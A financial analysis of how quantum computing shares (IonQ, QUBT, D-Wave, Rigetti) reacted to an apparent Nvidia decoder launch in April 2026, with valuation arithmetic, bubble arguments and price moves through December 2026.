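By the time Northland published its price targets, the rally had already brought D-Wave and Rigetti shares close to them. Northland advised investors to spread their money across the sector because it considered the technology much less likely to fail for the whole industry than for one company. Diversifying this way protects investors against choosing the wrong type of qubit, but it does little if the technology takes longer than expected, since a delay would hurt all the companies and their shares tend to rise and fall together.

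Other analysts had been more optimistic about IonQ than Northland since well before the launch. MarketBeat's *IonQ (NYSE:IONQ) Now Covered by Analysts at Northland Securities* gives an average target of $68.25, with ten Buy ratings, six Holds and one Sell. That average was 129 per cent above IonQ's last price before Ising came out. Apart from Northland's, the individual targets MarketBeat lists date from February, when Benchmark and Needham cut theirs to $65 and Rosenblatt repeated its $100 target. The rally therefore moved IonQ's price towards the targets analysts had already set for other reasons.

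These targets depend on forecasts that nobody can check for years. Rosenblatt set its first IonQ target at $70 by discounting its forecast of IonQ's 2030 revenue to the present and multiplying the result by 36.6, according to AllMind's *Rosenblatt initiates IonQ stock with Buy rating, sees quantum computing growth*. Small changes to the forecast or the multiple move the target by many dollars. Northland raised its IonQ target to $70 in June, and Barchart reports that its analyst was confident about what IonQ would demonstrate at an investor day in September.

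Some valuations are also circular. Gotrade reports that HSBC, which upgraded IBM on 28 April, valued IBM's quantum business at about $35 billion, and at up to $51 billion, by applying IonQ's and Rigetti's trading multiples. Under this method, a rise in IonQ's shares makes IBM's quantum business look more valuable even if IBM has made no progress. The method can show whether IBM is cheap relative to IonQ, but it can't show whether IonQ's own price is justified.

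Analysts disagreed most about QUBT. Cantor Fitzgerald had cut its target from $15 to $10, while Northland's was $20. Stock Analysis gives an average of $17.50 from six analysts. The gap is proportionally wider for the business itself, because much of each target is cash. The company had about $1.4 billion in cash and investments at the end of March, or $6.24 a share (Quantum Computing Inc., 2026). Subtracting that leaves $3.76 a share for the business at Cantor's target and $13.76 at Northland's, nearly four times as much.

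Northland's IonQ target is the most informative of these because it comes with a probability. AllMind's *Northland initiates IonQ stock coverage with outperform rating* says that $55 a share implies an enterprise value of $18 billion and a chance of about 20 per cent that IonQ achieves "Broad Quantum Advantage" by 2030. Enterprise value is market value minus cash, plus any debt. Broad advantage means, roughly, that quantum computers outperform ordinary ones on a wide range of useful tasks. If IonQ's business would be worthless without broad advantage, success must be worth $90 billion today, because 20 per cent of $90 billion is $18 billion.

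The same calculation gives the chance of success implied by IonQ's share price before and after the rally. IonQ had $3.1 billion in cash and investments at the end of March (IonQ, 2026). Excluding that money, investors valued the company at about $7.8 billion on 13 April and $14.8 billion on 20 April, implying a chance of success of 9 per cent before the launch and 16 per cent a week later. IonQ's own announcements and the recovering stock market presumably contributed to the increase. Even so, it is hard to see how a week's news could have nearly doubled IonQ's actual chance of success.

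### How much sooner the profits would have to come

Most of the bullish arguments are about time: Ising is supposed to bring useful quantum computers, and therefore profits, closer. This can be tested with the discounting formula

V = E / (1 + r)^T

V is the value today of a profit E that arrives in T years, and r is the yearly return that investors require. If the profit arrives *t* years sooner, V grows by a factor of (1 + r)^*t*. The size of the profit and the original date cancel out. A 35 per cent rise, about what QUBT gained in the launch week, therefore requires

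*t* = ln(1.35) / ln(1 + r)

At a required return of 15 per cent, *t* is 0.300 / 0.140, or 2.1 years.

This understates the change in expectations, because a company's cash does not become more valuable when quantum computers arrive sooner. Excluding cash, IonQ's value rose by 89 per cent in the launch week, and QUBT's rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. The table shows how many years sooner the profits would have to arrive to justify each rise.

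| Required return | QUBT's shares (+35%) | IonQ's shares (about +64%) | IonQ without cash (+89%) | QUBT without cash (×3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 5 |

A higher required return shortens the time needed because each year of waiting reduces present value by more. The last column is the least precise because QUBT's cash is so close to its market value before the launch that a $50 million error in the cash figure would change the nine-year result by about a year. Any reasonable cash figure still gives a large number of years.

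Nvidia's tests measured errors and decoding times, so estimating how much time Ising saves requires an assumption about how fast quantum computers are growing. At distance 13, a machine without the accurate decoder would need about 17 per cent more physical qubits to be equally reliable. The threefold gain at distance 31 is also equivalent to about 17 per cent more qubits, because each step up in distance adds proportionally fewer qubits on a large grid. If manufacturers double the number of qubits in their machines every two years, they add 17 per cent in a little over five months. At a required return of 15 per cent, receiving profits that much sooner raises their value by 6 or 7 per cent. To justify a 35 per cent rise in this way, Ising would have to halve the number of qubits a useful machine needs.

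More optimistic assumptions about hardware make Ising less valuable. Moadel writes that IonQ plans to have 2 million physical qubits and 80,000 logical ones by 2030. Starting from a few hundred physical qubits at most, it would have to double the number every four or five months, and at that pace a 17 per cent saving would gain it about a month. The plan allows only 25 physical qubits per logical qubit, whereas a surface code of distance 13 uses 337, so IonQ evidently intends to use other codes, which Nvidia's launch decoders do not handle.

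A believer in Ising could reply that its main benefit is faster research. If engineers spend hours calibrating a processor instead of days, they can test more designs in a year. If the profits were twelve years away, bringing them forward by 2.1 years would require the whole industry to progress about 22 per cent faster from now on. That is conceivable if calibration is a serious bottleneck, but Nvidia's launch figures provide no evidence of such a speed-up. The figures also cover only the first version of the software, and some investors may have been paying for later ones.

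Wedbush, another brokerage, suggested a much bigger acceleration in a note on IonQ from 23 April. It wrote that commercially useful quantum computing, once thought to be more than 15 years away, might now arrive within a few years, according to Placera's *IonQ Advances Quantum Roadmap, Shift Toward Engineering Execution, Wedbush Says*. If investors had moved their expected date from 15 years away to five, the share price should have roughly quadrupled, assuming a required return of 15 per cent a year. Wedbush, which rated IonQ Outperform, based its view on the company's own progress, including record fidelity and reliable movement of ions, rather than on Ising.

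The profits may also never come. Adding a probability of success, *p*, gives

V = *p* × E / (1 + r)^T

If *p* stays the same, it cancels out and the table above does not change. If *p* rises, the profits don't have to arrive as much sooner. An increase in *p* from 20 to 27 per cent would justify a 35 per cent rise in the share price with no change in the date. If Ising raised *p* only from 20 to 22 per cent, the profits would still have to arrive a year and a half sooner at a required return of 15 per cent. Long shots are very sensitive to good news because seven percentage points increase a 20 per cent chance by 35 per cent, but a 70 per cent chance by only 10 per cent.

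Investors in young technology companies often require a return of 20 or 30 per cent a year because many such companies fail. Someone who already accounts for failure through *p* should use a lower rate, perhaps 10 per cent, to avoid counting that risk twice. At 10 per cent a year, a 35 per cent rise takes 3.1 years.

The required return probably changed in April too. For profits twelve years away, a fall from 15 to 14 per cent raises their value by 11 per cent, and a fall to 12 per cent raises it by 37 per cent, slightly more than QUBT's gain. A three-point fall in a week would be extraordinary, but one point is plausible when investors hope that a war is ending. A one-point fall and the few per cent that the decoders might justify would together explain about half of QUBT's rise, though QUBT was among the companies with the least to gain from the decoders.

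### The bubble argument

Sean Williams, who writes for the Motley Fool, called the quantum sector a bubble. Much of the evidence for this view comes from price-to-sales ratios, which divide a company's market value by its revenue over the past twelve months. The ratios quoted for 20 April were 106 for IonQ, 283 for D-Wave and 870 for Rigetti. On the same day, QUBT's market value of $2.21 billion was about 3,240 times its 2025 revenue of $682,000.

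The quoted ratio of 106 for IonQ is too low. At that day's share price, it implies about 283 million shares, but the company had 366.6 million in April, which gives a ratio of 137. The quoted ratio may be based on the average number of shares during 2025, when IonQ was still issuing new ones. Moadel's figure of 130 is consistent with 366.6 million shares at that morning's opening price of $46.18. D-Wave's quoted ratio also looks low, because its short interest implies about 367 million shares and a ratio near 320.

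| Company | Quoted ratio | Ratio with April share counts | Without cash | Sales needed for a ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 106 | 137 | 114 | $397 million (3 times 2025) |
| D-Wave | 283 | about 320 | about 290 | about $180 million (7 times) |
| Rigetti | 870 | about 870 | about 790 | about $140 million (19 times) |
| QUBT | — | 3,240 | about 1,200 | $49 million (72 times) |

The cash figures for IonQ and QUBT are from the end of March. The others are from the end of 2025, so D-Wave's figure predates its purchase of Quantum Circuits, a maker of gate-model machines.

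Those who see a bubble often point out that leading companies in earlier technology booms seldom kept a price-to-sales ratio above 30 to 45 for long. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was typical. At its peak in March 2000, investors valued it at about $550 billion, or some 37 times its sales. A company needs many years of rapid growth to justify a very high ratio, and few manage that before competitors arrive or demand slows.

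The ceiling is a sensible warning about companies like Cisco, whose sales already gave a fair idea of the size of their market, but it is a weak rule for companies with almost no sales, because nearly all their value lies in products that do not exist yet. The ceiling is also based on a small sample of companies that people remember because they were famous in a boom.

Taken literally, the ceiling gives absurd results for QUBT. A ratio of 45 would value the company at $31 million, even though it had $1.4 billion in cash. The ratio is also unstable, and can fall sharply without QUBT selling more quantum computers. In the first quarter of 2026 QUBT's revenue jumped from $39,000 to $3.7 million, mainly because it had bought Luminar Semiconductor. Adding that quarter to the trailing revenue cuts the ratio at the 20 April price from 3,240 to about 510. Subtracting the cash from the company's market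 value and assuming four such quarters a year cuts it to 55, not far above the ceiling.

IonQ is a better test because it has substantial sales. It expected revenue of $225 million to $245 million in 2026. IonQ's value, excluding cash, was 33 times the midpoint of that forecast on 13 April, near the bottom of the 30-to-45 range, and 63 times on 20 April. On the measure most favorable to the company, the shares were expensive but within historical limits before the launch and well above them a week later. IonQ's planned purchase of SkyWater Technology, a chip manufacturer, would lower the ratio by adding revenue from an existing business.

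The other companies' ratios stay well above 45 even on optimistic forecasts. BMO Capital Markets later gave D-Wave a price target of $35 and, according to TipRanks, expected its revenue to reach $71 million in 2027. D-Wave's market value on 20 April was about 112 times that figure. Even if its share price did not rise, Rigetti would have to double its sales every year for more than four years to reach a ratio of 45.

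Optimists reply that the industry is growing quickly. Benzinga's *Quantum Stocks Are Booming* (2026) reports that 451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecast a rise in quantum revenue from about $2.5 billion in 2025 to nearly $9 billion in 2026, and found that 76 per cent of the businesses it surveyed expected material value from quantum computing within five years. The listed companies do not fit that forecast well. The six pure plays accounted for less than a tenth of 2025 revenue, and IonQ, the largest, expected to grow by about 80 per cent in 2026, including acquisitions, compared with some 250 per cent for the industry in the forecast. IonQ's first-quarter revenue of $64.7 million beat its own guidance by 30 per cent, but Quantum Computing Report puts its operating loss for the quarter at $271.5 million, more than four times its revenue, and a price-to-sales ratio does not reflect such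 costs.

A better reply is that these companies are unlikely to run out of money soon, unlike many internet companies after 2000. IonQ expected an adjusted loss of $310 million to $330 million for 2026, before interest, tax and various other costs, and its cash would cover more than nine years of losses at that rate. QUBT had operating expenses of $19.8 million in the first quarter and could keep paying them at that rate for over 17 years, even without the interest it earns. Much of this money came from selling new shares at high prices, so a bubble can leave a company with real assets even if the investors who bought those shares lose money.

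Investors who pay too much for a company's shares can lose money even if the company survives. Cisco's sales were higher in its 2002 financial year than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but by October 2002 its shares had lost almost 90 per cent of their value.

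## What happened to the shares by December 2026

Shares in QUBT, IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti rose well above their prices at the end of the launch week, but by mid-November 2026 all four had fallen below their pre-launch prices. IonQ climbed back above its pre-launch price in early December. The prices, in dollars, were as follows.

| Company | 13 April | 20 April | Highest since the launch | Latest | Since 13 April | Since 20 April |
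|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUBT | 7.27 | 9.83 | 14.45 (12 May) | 6.43 (4 November) | −12% | −35% |
| IonQ | 29.76 | about 48.7 | 72.07 (around 1 June) | 34.98 (3 December) | +18% | about −28% |
| D-Wave | 14.65 | 21.66 | at least 27.5 (27 May) | 8.51 (2 December) | −42% | −61% |
| Rigetti | 15.13 | about 19.1 to 19.5 | at least 22.8 (15 June) | 9.57 (2 December) | −37% | about −50% |

QUBT's peak is an intraday price from Twelve Data, and its latest close is from Equibles. IonQ's peak is its highest close in the year to mid-November, also from Equibles. It probably dates from around the start of June, because FinancialContent's *IonQ, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:IONQ) Stock Quote* shows a close of $65.66 on 4 June, down from $68.23 the day before. The peaks for D-Wave and Rigetti are minimum estimates. D-Wave's is calculated from its 68.5 per cent fall over the 120 trading days to 16 November,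 as reported by Equibles. The latest prices for both companies come from *Rigetti vs D-Wave* (Thoelcke, 2026), published shortly before the market opened on 2 December.

IonQ's gain over its April price probably shrank on 4 December, when the shares fell by more than 10 per cent. The $34.98 in the table is from the previous afternoon. If the shares closed near that price, a 10 per cent fall would have left them at about $31.50, still 6 per cent above the pre-launch price. A 15 per cent fall would have erased the gain. QUBT's price is a month older than the others, and a rise of only 13 per cent would have taken it back to $7.27, so it may have recovered too.

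### The slip in April and the rise in May

QUBT lost three-fifths of its launch-week gain in seven sessions. It closed at $8.28 on 29 April, then rose 9 per cent the next day.

With its first-quarter results on 6 May, IonQ raised its forecast for 2026 revenue from between $225 million and $245 million to between $260 million and $270 million. QUBT gained 9.4 per cent that day but lost 7.9 per cent the next, so any help from IonQ's news was brief.

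QUBT's most volatile day was 12 May. The shares opened at $12.70, a quarter above the previous close, reached $14.45 and finished at $11.78. Investors traded 141 million shares, almost as many as in the whole launch week. The likely cause was QUBT's first-quarter report, the first to include revenue from Luminar Semiconductor. The report probably came out on Monday 11 May, because QUBT published its next two quarterly reports on the second Monday of August and of November. By 19 May the price had fallen to $9.22, below its close at the end of the launch week.

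In May the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to provide more than $2 billion to nine quantum-related companies in exchange for minority stakes, according to Scott (2026), in *Quantum Computing Stocks IONQ, RGTI and QBTS Face Further Pressure*. This probably explains why QUBT rose 28.8 per cent over 21 and 22 May, almost exactly as much as it gained in the two days after Nvidia released Ising.

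Unlike Ising, the government's offer included money for quantum companies, though not much compared with their market values. D-Wave's agreement is for up to $100 million, about 1 per cent of its market value in late May. The government pays as D-Wave reaches technical milestones, and it had paid nothing by December. Rigetti's deal diluted its existing shareholders immediately. Investors may have cared more about the government's endorsement than about the money, much as they had with Nvidia's.

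IonQ peaked at about two and a half times its pre-launch price. Around the same time, Quantinuum, another large company that builds trapped-ion machines, sold 28 million shares at $60 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 4 June. The offering raised $1.7 billion and may have drawn some money away from quantum companies that were already listed.

### The falls in July and the autumn

In June the shares were already moving sharply without company news. On the 16th, all four fell by 5 to 7 per cent, undoing most of the previous day's rally (Moadel, 2026, *IonQ, Rigetti, D-Wave, and Quantum Computing Inc. All Fall 5% to 7%*). By 29 July, IonQ had fallen 39 per cent in a month to $32.86. Rigetti and D-Wave had each lost 30 per cent and QUBT 24 per cent.

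Scott blames a general retreat from expensive, unprofitable technology companies as investors reconsidered the value of chipmakers and AI infrastructure. The Defiance Quantum ETF, a fund that also holds companies in related fields, fell by 16 per cent over the same month, which supports that explanation. D-Wave's shares rose earlier in July when AT&T agreed to use more of its technology, but still ended up far lower.

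The shares then recovered, and on 24 September IonQ traded at $44.08, D-Wave at $17.23 and Rigetti at $16.28, according to *IonQ Rises 4% as Post-Breakthrough Buying Continues* (Moadel, 2026). All three were still above their prices on the eve of the launch, with IonQ up 48 per cent.

Quantum shares lost those gains as AI shares fell in October and November. In *Quantum Computing Stocks Treated As AI Proxies*, Scott (2026) writes that quantum shares increasingly moved with sentiment about AI, and reports sharp losses on 30 October after results from the big technology companies. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, fell 5.2 per cent. IonQ had fallen to $25.02 by late morning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IonQ Loses Nearly 13% in a Single Session, Erasing $1.5 Billion* (2026).

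The market's decline explains only part of the fall in D-Wave's shares. Between 24 September and 24 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 14 per cent, while D-Wave fell 61 per cent to $6.67. If D-Wave's beta to the index is between 2 and 4, roughly the range of estimates for QUBT, the market would account for a fall of 26 to 45 per cent.

IonQ also issued many new shares. In October the company sold $2 billion of stock at $40 a share, according to Qbitoro's *IonQ Stock (IONQ)*, and agreed to buy Elisity, a network security firm, for up to $1.3 billion in shares. By 13 November IonQ's share price was $28.88, 28 per cent below the price in the October sale.

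Strong results lifted the shares only briefly. IonQ rose 18 per cent on 6 November after beating third-quarter forecasts, and Rigetti rose 18 per cent and D-Wave 16 per cent alongside it, according to *IonQ Surges 18% on Beat and Raised Guidance* (Moadel, 2026). Rigetti and D-Wave had not yet published their own results. When they did, on 10 November, Rigetti's revenue was 60 per cent below expectations. Two days later the shares fell again after Rigetti's chief executive acknowledged that quantum computing had no proven return on investment yet, although *Rigetti Falls 5% After CEO Admits Quantum Can't Yet Prove ROI* (Moadel, 2026) also points to a high inflation figure that day. A rally on 23 November, linked to Jensen Huang, partly reversed within a day, according to *D-Wave Declines 9% as Quantum Stocks Reverse Monday's Surge* (Moadel, 2026).

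The share price swings in early December were related to encryption. On the evening of 2 December, the US National Security Agency and several large technology companies urged a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers (Grigera Naón, *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, 2026). This gave investors a reason to buy shares in quantum computing companies if they took it as a sign that powerful quantum computers were getting closer. IonQ shares rose 13 per cent between the opening of trading on 3 December and mid-afternoon, although the company had made no announcement of its own (24/7 Wall St., *IonQ Surges 13% With the Broader Quantum Sector in Tow*, 2026).

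On Friday 4 December a rumour spread that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to efficiently solve any problem that a quantum computer can. IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave each fell by more than 10 per cent, after gaining about 40 per cent earlier in the week, according to *OpenAI量子破解谣言来袭 比特币暴跌量子计算股重挫* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. OpenAI denied the rumour. Neither D-Wave nor Rigetti can have regained its pre-launch price that week, because even a 40 per cent rise from their 2 December prices would have left them at $11.91 and $13.40 respectively.

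### The businesses in the third quarter

While the shares were falling, revenue grew at three of the four companies. Their third-quarter results, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Company | Revenue | Revenue a year earlier | Operating loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 173.8 | 39.9 | about 433 | +564.0 |
| QUBT | 9.5 | about 0.4 | — | about −16 |
| D-Wave | 4.5 | 3.7 | about 54 | −48.2 |
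| Rigetti | 1.4 | 1.9 | 33.2 | −3.1 |

Most of these figures come from *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (Heffernan, 2026). The QUBT figures come from *Quantum Computing (NASDAQ:QUBT) Announces Earnings Results* (Bannon, 2026), and its net loss is calculated from a loss of $0.07 a share. IonQ's third-quarter operating loss is its loss of $1,041.8 million for the first nine months of the year minus its losses for the first two quarters.

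IonQ's profit also came from warrant accounting. Its shares rose in the second quarter, which added about $1.6 billion to its reported costs and produced a net loss of $1.87 billion. When the shares fell in the third quarter, IonQ booked a gain of $896.2 million, although the business itself lost more than it had in the second quarter.

Much of IonQ's growth came from SkyWater, the chip manufacturer it acquired at the end of July, which supplied $83.5 million of third-quarter revenue. Revenue from the rest of the company still grew by 127 per cent, to $90.3 million. IonQ now expects revenue of $505 million to $515 million for 2026, more than twice its forecast at the time of the launch, and has $1.2 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil.

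D-Wave took $37.4 million of orders between January and September, about seven times as much as a year earlier, but only $1.9 million of that came in the third quarter, a fall of 19 per cent. Its nine-month revenue halved to $10.4 million. D-Wave expects to deliver its $20 million machine for Florida Atlantic University before the end of the year. Rigetti's forecast of about $20 million for 2026 depends on its Indian customer accepting a system in the fourth quarter. Neither company is short of money. At the third quarter's rate of operating losses, D-Wave's $503.4 million would last more than two years and Rigetti's $497.1 million nearly four.

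Price-to-sales ratios have fallen because share prices are lower and, at IonQ and QUBT, revenue is higher. IonQ's ratio fell from 137 on 20 April to 33 on 13 November, which is within the range that leaders of earlier technology booms sustained. QUBT's fell from about 3,240 to about 77, based on its November price and revenue up to September. D-Wave's fell only from about 320 to about 250, because its revenue over the past twelve months had dropped almost as steeply as its shares.

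QUBT's market value in early November was $1.46 billion, not much more than the roughly $1.3 billion in cash and investments it held at the end of June. Investors were therefore valuing its technology and prospects at about $150 million. That was less than just before the Ising launch, even though quarterly revenue had grown from $198,000 to $9.5 million in three quarters.

By early December, more than seven months after investors bought quantum shares because of Ising, no company appears to have reported revenue or a measured technical gain from it. IonQ attributed the growth of its main business to sales of its Tempo and Superion machines. It announced an advance in error decoding in September, but Nvidia had named it as a user of only Ising's calibration model. The lack of reported gains is only weak evidence that Ising is useless, because companies would not list savings from faster calibration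 separately in their quarterly results.

### What the reversal proves

The shares' later fall below their old prices does not show that investors overpaid in April. Ising's effect on QUBT in November is the difference between its actual price and the price it would have had without Ising, which nobody can observe. Suppose Ising had permanently made QUBT 8 per cent more valuable. The shares closed at $6.43 on 4 November, so without Ising they would have closed at $5.95. Both prices are below the 13 April price of $7.27.

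Six months is also long enough for ordinary price swings to hide even a large effect. Equibles puts QUBT's volatility at 88 per cent a year. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so over the 198 days from 20 April to 4 November it comes to

88% × √(198/365) ≈ 65%

QUBT fell from $9.83 to $6.43, a drop of 0.42 on this measure's logarithmic scale, or about two-thirds of one standard deviation. If prices follow a bell curve on that scale with no trend, a share this volatile would fall at least that far about one time in four. QUBT's decline is therefore poor evidence about any single piece of news from April. The other three shares add little evidence because they tend to fall on the same days for the same reasons.

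These shares can move sharply without any news. Moadel (2026), in *Infleqtion Soars 10%, Rigetti Jumps 9%, IonQ Climbs 7%*, describes a Friday in August when shares in five pure-play quantum companies rose 7 to 10 per cent, although none of the companies had announced anything. Most had gained only slightly more on the day Nvidia released Ising.

The timing of the falls is more informative. If investors had gradually worked out that Ising was worth little to these companies, the shares should have fallen over the following weeks. QUBT's did at first, and its drop in late April is the best sign of an overreaction. But the May rally interrupted that decline, and the later ones came during a wider retreat from technology and AI shares. A fall in the broad market cannot explain them, because a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 0.5 per cent over the 120 trading days to 13 November, while IonQ lost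 54.6 per cent.

Of the four companies' shares, IonQ's held up best and D-Wave's did worst. Revenue explains this more simply than Ising does, since IonQ's nine-month revenue more than quadrupled while D-Wave's halved. The order would also fit an effect from Ising, because IonQ was the only one of the four that Nvidia had named as a user, and D-Wave had little use for the software.

On 13 November IonQ's share price was 3 per cent lower than before the launch, but its market value had risen from $10.9 billion to $12.5 billion because it had issued more shares. It had at least 432 million shares by then, up from 366.6 million in April, and had used the new ones to raise cash and buy other businesses.

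IonQ issued 50 million shares to raise its $2 billion in October. At the pre-launch price of $29.76, it would have needed to issue 67 million. Ising probably accounts for little of the difference, since so much else had moved the price by then.

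## Other occasions when Nvidia news moved quantum shares

Quantum shares moved sharply on at least eight other days between January 2025 and November 2026 while Nvidia was in the news. They fell on four of those days and rose on the other four. The biggest move was a fall of about 40 per cent after a remark by Jensen Huang.

| Date | News | Move that day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2025 | Huang has said very useful quantum computers are 15 to 30 years away | IonQ −39%, Rigetti −45% | Still depressed in mid-March, more than recovered by October |
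| 17 March 2025 | Nvidia's conference begins, with a Quantum Day to come | D-Wave +9.4%, QUBT +15.5% | D-Wave fell 18% on Quantum Day |
| 20 March 2025 | Quantum Day | D-Wave −18% | More than recovered by October |
| 11 June 2025 | Huang sees an "inflection point" | QUBT +32%, Rigetti +17%, IonQ +7% (morning) | Gains shrank later that day |
| 28 October 2025 | Nvidia announces NVQLink | IonQ −9%, D-Wave −8.7% | Up 4 to 5% the next day |
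| 23 September 2026 | IonQ is to install a computer at Nvidia's research centre | IonQ +11%, D-Wave +5%, Rigetti +4% (morning) | Mostly gone by the close |
| 12 November 2026 | Huang resigns | IonQ −8%, Rigetti and D-Wave −5% | IonQ lost more than another quarter by 20 November |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia reinstates Huang | Rigetti and D-Wave +15%, IonQ +14%, QUBT +10% | Partly reversed the next day |

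### Huang's forecasts in 2025

On 7 January 2025 a Wall Street analyst asked Huang about the prospects for quantum computing. He replied that 15 years would be early for very useful machines and 30 late, but that "a whole bunch of us" would believe a forecast of 20. The next day all four companies' shares fell by more than 35 per cent, and Cyprus Mail's *Quantum computing stocks take a hit* (2025) put the loss of market value at more than $5 billion. According to Axios' *Quantum computing stock bubble pops after Nvidia CEO warning* (2025), Rigetti had risen by more than 1,800 per cent in the year before, so an investor who had held the shares throughout still had about ten times their money after the fall.

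If investors require a return of 15 per cent a year and decide that IonQ's profits will arrive three and a half years later than they had thought, its shares should fall 39 per cent. The shares gained about 64 per cent in the launch week of April 2026, almost exactly the rise needed to recover from such a fall.

Huang's opinion deserved some weight because Nvidia works with many makers of quantum computers, but he had not been talking about these companies in particular. In March he said he had not known that any quantum companies were listed (King, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says he was surprised that publicly held quantum firms exist*).

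Nvidia held its first Quantum Day on 20 March 2025, during its annual conference, and invited quantum computing executives. Investors bought shares in the sector beforehand, and on Monday 17 March D-Wave rose 9.4 per cent and QUBT 15.5 per cent, according to Reuters' *Quantum computing, AI stocks rise as Nvidia kicks off annual conference*. The report also lists Quantum Corp, which rose 23.1 per cent, among the quantum computing shares, although the company sells data storage.

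On the day of the event, Huang took back his January forecast and joked that he had invited his guests "to explain why he was wrong". NBC New York reported that D-Wave fell 18 per cent. Dyos (2025), in *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations*, blames the speakers' cautious tone. Investors who had bought on Monday in the hope of a big announcement also had a reason to sell once the event was over.

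In Paris on 11 June, Huang said that quantum computing had reached an inflection point and would solve "some interesting problems" in the coming years. QUBT was up 32 per cent that morning, at $19.96, while the S&P 500 was flat, according to Kalkine Media's *Quantum stocks surge as Nvidia CEO says technology reaching 'inflection point'* (2025). Huang had made similar comments in March, according to Mukherjee's *Nvidia CEO says quantum computing is at an inflection point* (2025). His comments therefore coincided with a steep fall in March and a steep rise in June. The most likely reason is that investors' expectations differed. They had been waiting all week for Quantum Day in March, but few can have bought quantum shares in anticipation of the Paris speech.

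### NVQLink and IonQ's machine at Nvidia

NVQLink, Nvidia's system for connecting quantum processors to its GPUs, is the closest parallel to Ising, because in both cases Nvidia launched a product for the whole industry and named the companies working with it. Quantum shares rose at first on 28 October 2025, but IonQ finished down 9 per cent and D-Wave down 8.7 per cent. The US Commerce Department had denied negotiating to buy stakes in quantum companies, according to Particle.news' *Quantum Stocks Swing as Nvidia Outlines GPU–Quantum Links*. The department signed letters of intent for such stakes seven months later. David Williams, an analyst at Benchmark, thought investors had misread the news, since NVQLink should help companies such as IonQ and Rigetti.

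The shares recovered part of the loss on Wednesday. GuruFocus' *Quantum Computing Stocks Rally After Nvidia Unveils Breakthrough NVQLink Tech* gives gains of about 3 per cent for Rigetti, 4 per cent for IonQ and 5 per cent each for D-Wave and QUBT, and suggests that being named as partners helped Rigetti and IonQ. But Nvidia listed IonQ, Rigetti and Infleqtion as partners and not D-Wave or QUBT, which gained slightly more. Over the two days IonQ still lost about 5 per cent and D-Wave about 4 per cent. If the Commerce Department had not commented until the following week, investors might now associate NVQLink with a rise in quantum shares.

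Investors distinguished more clearly between companies on 23 September 2026, when IonQ announced that its Superion 256 would be the first quantum computer installed at Nvidia's quantum research centre. *IonQ Surges 11% as NVIDIA Research Center Deal Follows Error-Decoder Breakthrough* (Moadel, 2026) reported that IonQ was up 11 per cent that morning. D-Wave and Rigetti, which had no news, were up 5 and 4 per cent.

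Nvidia's part in IonQ's gain is uncertain because IonQ had announced a new decoder the evening before. The company had tested the decoder on simulated circuits of up to 408 logical qubits and more than 31.5 million operations, and said that decoding added almost no delay. The decoder runs on a single ordinary processor, so if it works as well on real machines, IonQ will have less need for Nvidia's GPUs in decoding.

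Most of the morning's gains had gone by the close. IonQ traded at $45.29 when it was up 11 per cent, so it must have closed at about $40.80 the day before. On 24 September it traded at $44.08, up 4 per cent, which implies a close of about $42.40 on the day of the announcement, a gain of only about 4 per cent. By the same calculation, D-Wave finished that day about 4 per cent lower and Rigetti about 3 per cent lower. The gains of companies without news reversed within hours, as Moadel had warned they could.

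### Huang's departure and return

ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported Huang's resignation on the morning of 12 November 2026. IonQ fell 8 per cent that day, and Rigetti and D-Wave fell 5 per cent. Moadel blamed a high inflation figure and the Rigetti chief executive's remark about returns on investment. IonQ fell further than Rigetti, which suggests the remark was not the main cause. Investors had at least three pieces of bad news to respond to that day, and the daily prices don't show how much each contributed to the falls.

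Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on Monday 23 November. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Reinstatement Sparks Quantum Rally* (Prior, 2026) reports that Rigetti and D-Wave rose 15 per cent, IonQ 14 per cent and QUBT 10 per cent, and that Rigetti had released no news. Nvidia's announcement did not mention quantum computing.

The rise was about as large as the one on 14 April but had a different cause. The Nasdaq opened 7.3 per cent higher and Nvidia 32 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). A share with a beta of 2 would gain 14.6 per cent when the index gains 7.3 per cent, and IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti gained almost exactly that much. On 14 April the Nasdaq had risen only 1.96 per cent, too little to account for most of that day's gains. The comparison is rough because 7.3 per cent is an opening figure and the index may have closed higher or lower.

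Scott (2026) reported in *Quantum Sector Sheds Hundreds Of Millions In Market Value* that by Tuesday afternoon D-Wave was down 9 per cent, Rigetti and QUBT 7 per cent, and IonQ 5 per cent. D-Wave had lost about two-thirds of Monday's gain, QUBT about three-quarters and IonQ two-fifths. QUBT traded at $4.39, nearly a third below its price in early November. At that price, its market value was about $1 billion, less than the roughly $1.3 billion it held in cash and investments.

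### Rises without Nvidia

On Friday 21 August 2026 Infleqtion rose 10 per cent, Rigetti 9 per cent, and IonQ, D-Wave and QUBT 7 per cent each. None of them had announced anything. Moadel suggests that investors were hoping for government contracts and funding, including up to $100 million each for Infleqtion and Rigetti. However, the Commerce Department had signed its letters of intent in May, so it is unclear why investors would have bought on that Friday.

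The Nasdaq 100 was up only 0.3 per cent that day, so the wider market cannot have produced these gains or reversed them. The Defiance Quantum ETF was up just 0.5 per cent because it mostly holds larger, more diversified technology companies. A month later, on the eve of IonQ's announcement about Nvidia's research centre, IonQ and D-Wave were trading below their prices before the August rise, and Rigetti was only about 2 per cent above its own.

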